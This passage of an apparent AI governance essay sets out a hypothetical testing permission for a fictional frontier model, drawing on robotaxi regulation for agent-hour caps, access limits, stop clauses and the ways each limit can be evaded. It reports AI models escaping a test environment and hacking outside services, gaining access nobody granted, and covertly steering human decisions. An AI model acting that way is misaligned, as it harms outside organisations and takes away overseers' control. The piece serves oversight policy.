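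This answers most of the objection, though a confidential report is safe only if the office holding it is secure. The four measures are less sensitive because they are counts and dates. Someone who stole Dunlin's April figures would learn that the company had a useful model and that 900 people used it, but not how to build one or get past its monitors. The notice about new access is more sensitive because it would show an attacker which systems the model can reach, so it should go only to the regulator.

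Developers also worry about embarrassment. Confidentiality cannot entirely remove that worry because, as Charnock and colleagues admit, a regulator may read a private report and find the company's practices inadequate. But finding inadequate practices is a large part of a regulator's purpose. More seriously, companies may avoid investigating their own practices if they have to disclose what they find. Officials can reduce that temptation by treating a promptly reported fault much more leniently than a concealed one. The DMV let Cruise keep half its fleet running after the fire truck collision, but suspended its driverless permits after a later crash over which it felt misled.

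### What a regulator could take back from a developer

Dunlin could stop some of its April uses of the model without stopping the others. It could remove the model's access to training code while engineers kept using it for product code. It could also require a person to approve each action, limit the number of copies, or restrict the model to the ten researchers who had it in January. The last option would resemble Cruise's position after October 2023, when the company had lost its driverless permits but could still test with a safety driver. Dunlin's researchers could look for the fault, and any failures would do much less damage.

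Dunlin can take these partial measures only if it has kept the activities separate. If every copy of the model uses the same credentials, nobody can cut off its access to training code without cutting off everything else. Engineers also need a fallback, such as the previous model, or managers will be under great pressure to restore access before anyone has found the cause.

Withdrawing permission removes less of the hazard with a model than with a car. When the DMV barred Waymo from the freeways, the hazard to road workers ended as soon as the cars left. If Dunlin removed its model from the training code in April, code the model had already written could still be in the successor. A regulator would therefore need the power to order a review of that code, and Dunlin would need a record of which changes the model had made. Without that record, Dunlin might have to either trust all the code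 or start again.

At present, only Dunlin's managers clearly have the authority to order any of this. They can revoke a model's credentials within minutes, faster than any agency could act, but they also lose the most when the work stops. The outside evaluators Anthropic has invited can report a problem but have no legal power to halt the model's use.

Governments have some powers similar to withdrawing permission for an AI model. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the market, but this may not help if the company has only used the model internally. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce used export controls to interrupt access to two models that Anthropic had already released. Once a company has met New York's filing requirement, that requirement does not limit how the company uses a model.

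California could take Waymo off its freeways in six days, but it has no similar power over the AI developers based there. SB 53 relies on civil penalties, which the attorney general has to seek in court. The law caps the penalty for each violation at $1 million. That is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a developer at the law's $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for Dunlin, whose revenue is several times the threshold.

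## A worked example of a testing permission for a frontier model

A testing permission for an AI model can use much the same clauses as one for a robotaxi, although some have to measure different things. The illustrative permission below belongs to Dunlin, the fictional AI developer with 3,000 staff, and covers Plover, the model Dunlin finished training in January 2027. Ten researchers have spent the month testing Plover. Suppose that before any engineer uses it for real work, Dunlin's managers write down what the next eight weeks are for and what would end them.

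### The permission

An agent here is one running copy of Plover, and an agent-hour is one agent running for an hour. A serious incident is one in which Plover damages a system, gets access that nobody gave it, or conceals what it did.

| Clause | Dunlin's permission for Plover (an illustration) | Robotaxi counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out how often Plover makes harmful or unapproved changes while fixing bugs in product code | Zoox's demonstration was meant to teach the company about early riders |
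| Named users | 50 employees: the 10 researchers and 40 engineers | A list of permitted cars, with trained staff to supervise them |
| Outsiders and payment | None | Zoox could carry the public but not charge fares |
| Tasks and access | Bug fixes on a separate copy of the product code; a person reviews each fix before Dunlin uses it. No training code, model weights, customer data or open internet | Listed roads, top speeds and weather |
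| Cap | 2,000 agent-hours and 1 billion tokens of output a week, including any agents that Plover starts | 50 Zoox cars at a time, until the company had reported to NHTSA and met it |
| Changes that need approval | Any new user, task, tool, access or model version, or a new way of combining agents. Repairs that only reduce access can go ahead with same-day notice | Zoox had to ask before "any alteration" of how its cars operated |
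| Reports | Serious incidents within a day, including those with similar Dunlin models; users, hours, tokens and access every week | Crashes within a business day, mileage every month, and injuries involving near-identical cars abroad within 72 hours |
| Expiry | March 28, 2027, when Plover's access ends automatically | One year for Zoox's demonstration |
| Evidence for the next stage | At least 12,000 agent-hours with no serious incident; reviewers catch all of 30 planted faults; a description of the whole test as it would become, beside the January one | In California, 50,000 miles and a safety case |
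| Who may stop it | Any user can stop their own agents, and the safety officer on duty can stop all of them. Restarting takes the officer and an outside evaluator | A safety driver or remote assistant can stop a car, and NHTSA can suspend the permission |

The ban on customer data and model weights follows Charnock and colleagues' examples of uses a company might prohibit. Dunlin reports serious incidents within a day because a model can do much more damage in the time the law normally allows for reporting the most serious ones. According to Kwon and Casper, that limit is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

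The evidence clause uses the same arithmetic as robotaxi mileage. If Plover works for 12,000 hours without a serious incident, Dunlin can be 95 percent confident that such incidents happen less than once every 4,000 hours. That would justify a somewhat larger test of the same kind of work, but not the 40,000 hours a week that Dunlin's model was working by April when nobody had set a limit. At that volume, a rate just below one in 4,000 hours could mean nearly ten serious incidents a week.

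The planted faults test whether reviewers read Plover's code, since a reviewer who approves everything unread leaves much the same paperwork as one who reads everything. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) recommends such tests and points out that American airport security already tests screeners by adding images of fictitious weapons to their X-ray displays. If Dunlin's reviewers catch all 30 faults, they probably miss fewer than one in ten faults of that kind.

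One person can stop the test, but restarting it takes two, because a mistaken restart could repeat the harm while a mistaken stop only delays Dunlin's work. OpenAI had to stop and restart its own research in the summer of 2026. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company halted some of the work in which its models could run code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. A month later it was still holding back its largest planned run of one type of training until smaller runs had produced more evidence about the model's behavior. OpenAI admits that the new security requirements brought "great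 cost and delays", so Dunlin's managers should expect using their stop clause to be expensive.

### A request for more users

In the fourth week, Dunlin's head of engineering asks to add 250 people because the first 40 engineers all work on similar code. The reason is good, and Dunlin can add them to the list of users without raising the total weekly hours. Each person would then have less than seven hours of agent time a week instead of 40. If the head of engineering also wants the total to rise in proportion, to 12,000 hours a week, the test would be six times as large, and the request has to wait for the evidence.

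A cap on users alone would have controlled very little. If each of the original 50 users ran 200 agents, Dunlin would have 10,000 agents at work without adding a user. People already run this many agents. The head of Anthropic's coding product was managing "maybe a few hundred" one morning in June 2026, and on some days thousands or tens of thousands, according to *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code* (Goldman, 2026).

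In September 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The agents took about 88 hours, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). That would be about 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous running for a single agent, but the true figure is lower because OpenAI moved some of the agents over from other problems partway through. Dunlin's 50 users could still run an effort of that size in under four days. Under a weekly cap of 2,000 agent-hours, though, 10,000 agents would use up the allowance in 12 minutes.

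Headcount is also a poor measure of growth in agent use. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median user in the company's research department generated 56 times as much output with its coding agent in June 2026 as in November 2025. By November 2026 OpenAI's research staff were using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, and Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, according to Pistillo and colleagues. At OpenAI's ratio, 50 people would use 11,400 agent-hours a week. Dunlin should still keep its list of users, because the list makes somebody answerable for each agent.

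### Caps on hours, computing power and access

For each limit Dunlin set, the table shows how long an effort the size of OpenAI's (880,000 agent-hours and 130 billion tokens) would take if that were the only limit.

| Limit | Time for an effort of that size | An easy way around it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 users | 88 hours | Give each user more agents |
| 2,000 agent-hours a week | More than 8 years | Run each agent faster, or count a group of agents as one |
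| 1 billion tokens a week | 2.5 years | Move the work to a similar model that the cap does not cover |
| No access to training code | 88 hours, on other work | Have a person paste in the code that the model writes |

Agent-hours are easy to understand, and they leave room for useful work if Dunlin sets the number sensibly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety research project that nine agents carried out in 800 hours for about $18,000. Plover's cap would allow two such projects a week. Dunlin's permission counts every hour that an agent is running, including time spent waiting for a person. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as reporting that sessions with its models spend around 80 percent of their time waiting this way, so if the permission excluded those waits, Dunlin could report a fifth as many hours for the same work.

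Limiting a model's hours also does not limit what it achieves in that time. Before turning to Navier–Stokes, nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents spent about 50 hours settling a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. That is around 5,000 agent-hours, which Plover's cap would allow in two and a half weeks.

Computing power is harder to disguise, because it appears in electricity use and on invoices. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried that week would have cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model. Any finance department would notice a bill that large. At the same price, Plover's cap comes to $50,000 a week, or $200 per user per working day. By August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 a day, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*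 (2026), so Dunlin's engineers would have to do much of their work with older models.

Work does move to other models when a company restricts one. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI limited Astra to more secure systems. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models for one type of training fell by 59 percent, and about 85 percent of the freed computing power went to other models. OpenAI itself disclosed the shift, and such a restriction is partly meant to move work to weaker models. But the shift becomes an evasion if the substitute is nearly as capable as the restricted model. For example, Dunlin could train a smaller model on Plover's answers and run it without limit. The cap should therefore cover every model more capable than those Dunlin has already approved for general use.

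Limits on access do the most to prevent harm, because an agent that cannot reach the training code cannot change it, however many hours it works. But they don't limit volume, and people can get around them by copying the model's output by hand or letting a second model carry out the first one's instructions. A model may also gain access on its own, as early versions of Claude Mythos Preview did. Dunlin needs all three limits, but if it could enforce only one strictly, it should choose access.

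### A request for the training code

In the sixth week, the team building Plover's successor asks to let Plover speed up a slow program that feeds data into training. The team points out that Plover has worked 10,000 hours on product code without a serious incident.

Dunlin should refuse. The record is good evidence about product code, but a fault in training code can end up in the next model. The permission is also broader than the task. Pistillo and colleagues contrast an agent that makes code run faster with an automated researcher that could shape how a successor is trained and tested. The team wants the first kind of help, but permission to edit the training code would give Plover some of the second kind's influence over the next model. The longer waiting period Dario Amodei has proposed would rule out this use in early March anyway.

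Plover could still work on a copy of the program, which Dunlin would later discard, and the team could attach the results to an application for the next stage. In that stage, Plover might propose changes to the real code but could not start a training run, and Dunlin would record every change so that it could undo them all.

People have to make this decision, and make it independently. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list the decisions they reserve for humans, such as approving large training runs or internal deployments. They cite a trial in which, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. If Plover drafts the application for its own wider access, the managers who sign it may do little more than accept Plover's argument. Dunlin should have engineers outside the successor team write the case for and against.

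### A request from a paying partner

A bank then offers Dunlin $2 million to let 20 of the bank's security staff use Plover for three months to find security flaws in the bank's software. The permission doesn't allow outside users or payment, so Dunlin can't accept the offer under it. Giving the bank access would also count as deployment under California and New York law, so Dunlin would first have to publish a report on Plover's risks.

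Payment would make the test harder to stop, as it does with other paid previews, because a bank that has paid for three months will expect the full term. Plover would also be doing a new kind of work. A model that fixes bugs well may be dangerously good at breaking into systems, and Dunlin's eight weeks of bug fixes would not have tested for that.

Refusing has a downside, because the bank's customers would be safer if somebody found the security holes. Dunlin could offer to have a few of its own named users run Plover on an isolated copy of the bank's software, free of charge and within the weekly cap. It would first need to approve the new task and test Plover's hacking ability. The bank would get a list of faults to fix, and Plover would stay inside Dunlin. If the bank insists on having the model itself, Dunlin should review the request as a release to customers.

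### Where the comparison with cars fails

NHTSA could list Zoox's cars one by one because each has an identification number and takes time to build. Dunlin can start a thousand copies of Plover in minutes and delete them an hour later, so a list of copies would be out of date before anyone read it. Counting hours and tokens solves most of this problem because it measures total use regardless of the number of copies, as mileage does for a fleet of cars. Dunlin would also have to tie each copy to a named user, or nobody could check the totals.

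A model's abilities change with its tools and instructions, whereas a robotaxi's driving ability doesn't depend on how a passenger words the destination. OpenAI's mathematical agents could run code, consult a stored copy of the internet and send one another messages. Staff gave them the Euler result to build on, passed useful ideas between groups and replaced the model with a newer version partway through. Testing one copy of Plover on answering questions would be poor evidence of what a group like that could do. Dunlin's permission therefore counts new tools, model versions and ways of combining agents as changes, and the tests before each stage should use the strongest arrangement its engineers can build. Nobody can approve every prompt, so a user may still discover an ability that the tests missed.

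The people at risk from a car are on or near its route, and a regulator can keep it away from a school or a freeway. The closest equivalent for a model is a limit on which networks it can reach. That limit failed in OpenAI's case, and the five services that OpenAI's models hacked in July had no part in the test and no reason to expect it. Dunlin cannot warn everyone Plover might affect, but it can put several barriers between Plover and the internet, so that a single failure does not give Plover access, and promise to notify any organization Plover reaches within a day of the incident. These measures protect outsiders less than route limits protect pedestrians, which is a good reason to start with a smaller test than the benefits alone would suggest.

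Safety researchers need much of the access that the permission forbids. To learn whether Plover would sabotage its successor's training, they have to give it something that looks like the real training code and see what it does. Carmakers can run dangerous tests on a closed track, and Dunlin could similarly give its ten researchers a separate allowance of hours on isolated machines with dummy code. OpenAI put safety and alignment work first when it moved projects to its more secure systems in August. Dunlin's isolated machines should not have weaker barriers, because the models that hacked Hugging Face escaped from a test environment. Some tests will need the real system, and Dunlin should approve those one at a time.

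The largest difference is that no outside body has to approve Dunlin's testing. Zoox could not lawfully run its demonstration beyond NHTSA's terms, but Dunlin wrote its own permission and can rewrite it. OpenAI told the US government "voluntarily" that it planned to delay Astra, a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause the training of models it could not control. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the former OpenAI director Helen Toner welcomes the company's pause and argues that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, though the article adds that nothing guarantees they will.

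Dunlin can make its permission harder to ignore. It could include the terms in the safety framework that California requires it to publish and follow, so that breaking them might bring a penalty. It could also give its outside evaluator a contractual right to keep a stopped test from restarting. But Dunlin can amend the framework and let the contract lapse, so neither measure amounts to a regulator's approval. Two bills introduced in the House in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give federal officials emergency powers over AI, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Officials could use these to end a test that has gone wrong, but Dunlin could still begin one without their approval. Kwon and Casper mention a more ordinary sanction, barring a company from releasing products until it shows that its internal use complies. A ban would matter to Dunlin, which earns its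 revenue from customers, but not to a developer that keeps its best models for itself.

### Hidden work and slower defenses

Critics could argue that a permission like this would make Dunlin less safe. An engineer with a deadline who has used up the week's hours may turn to an unlisted older snapshot of Plover, or run the work under a colleague's name. Managers may describe a new model as a minor variant to avoid having to apply. Dunlin's safety officer would then receive weekly reports on Plover without knowing what the rest of the company was doing. Kwon and Casper similarly warn that overly strict rules could discourage useful experiments.

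This is a strong argument against a slow or petty permission. Engineers have much less reason to hide work if they can get an answer to a small request within two days and nobody punishes them for reporting a mistake. Dunlin should also compare the hours in its reports with the total computing power its models use, because hidden agents still run on the company's machines. The argument is weaker against having a permission at all. Without one, an engineer who gives Plover access to the training code has no reason to hide it, but the safety officer still may not hear about it.

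Critics could also say that the permission would slow down defenders but not attackers. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and argues that automated researchers could help make AI systems safer. If criminals attacked Dunlin's own network in the third week, the company would be foolish to leave its best model idle just because the engineers had used up their 2,000 hours.

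NHTSA dealt with a similar problem in its letter to Zoox. The letter let a car leave its permitted route temporarily to react safely to an emergency, but required a report afterward if anyone had been at risk. Dunlin could let its safety officer lift the cap on hours for up to three days during an attack, as long as the evaluator is told the same day and Plover still cannot touch the training code or model weights. The exception should cover only events that Dunlin could not have planned for. Dunlin can schedule routine searches for weaknesses, so they belong in an ordinary request for more hours.
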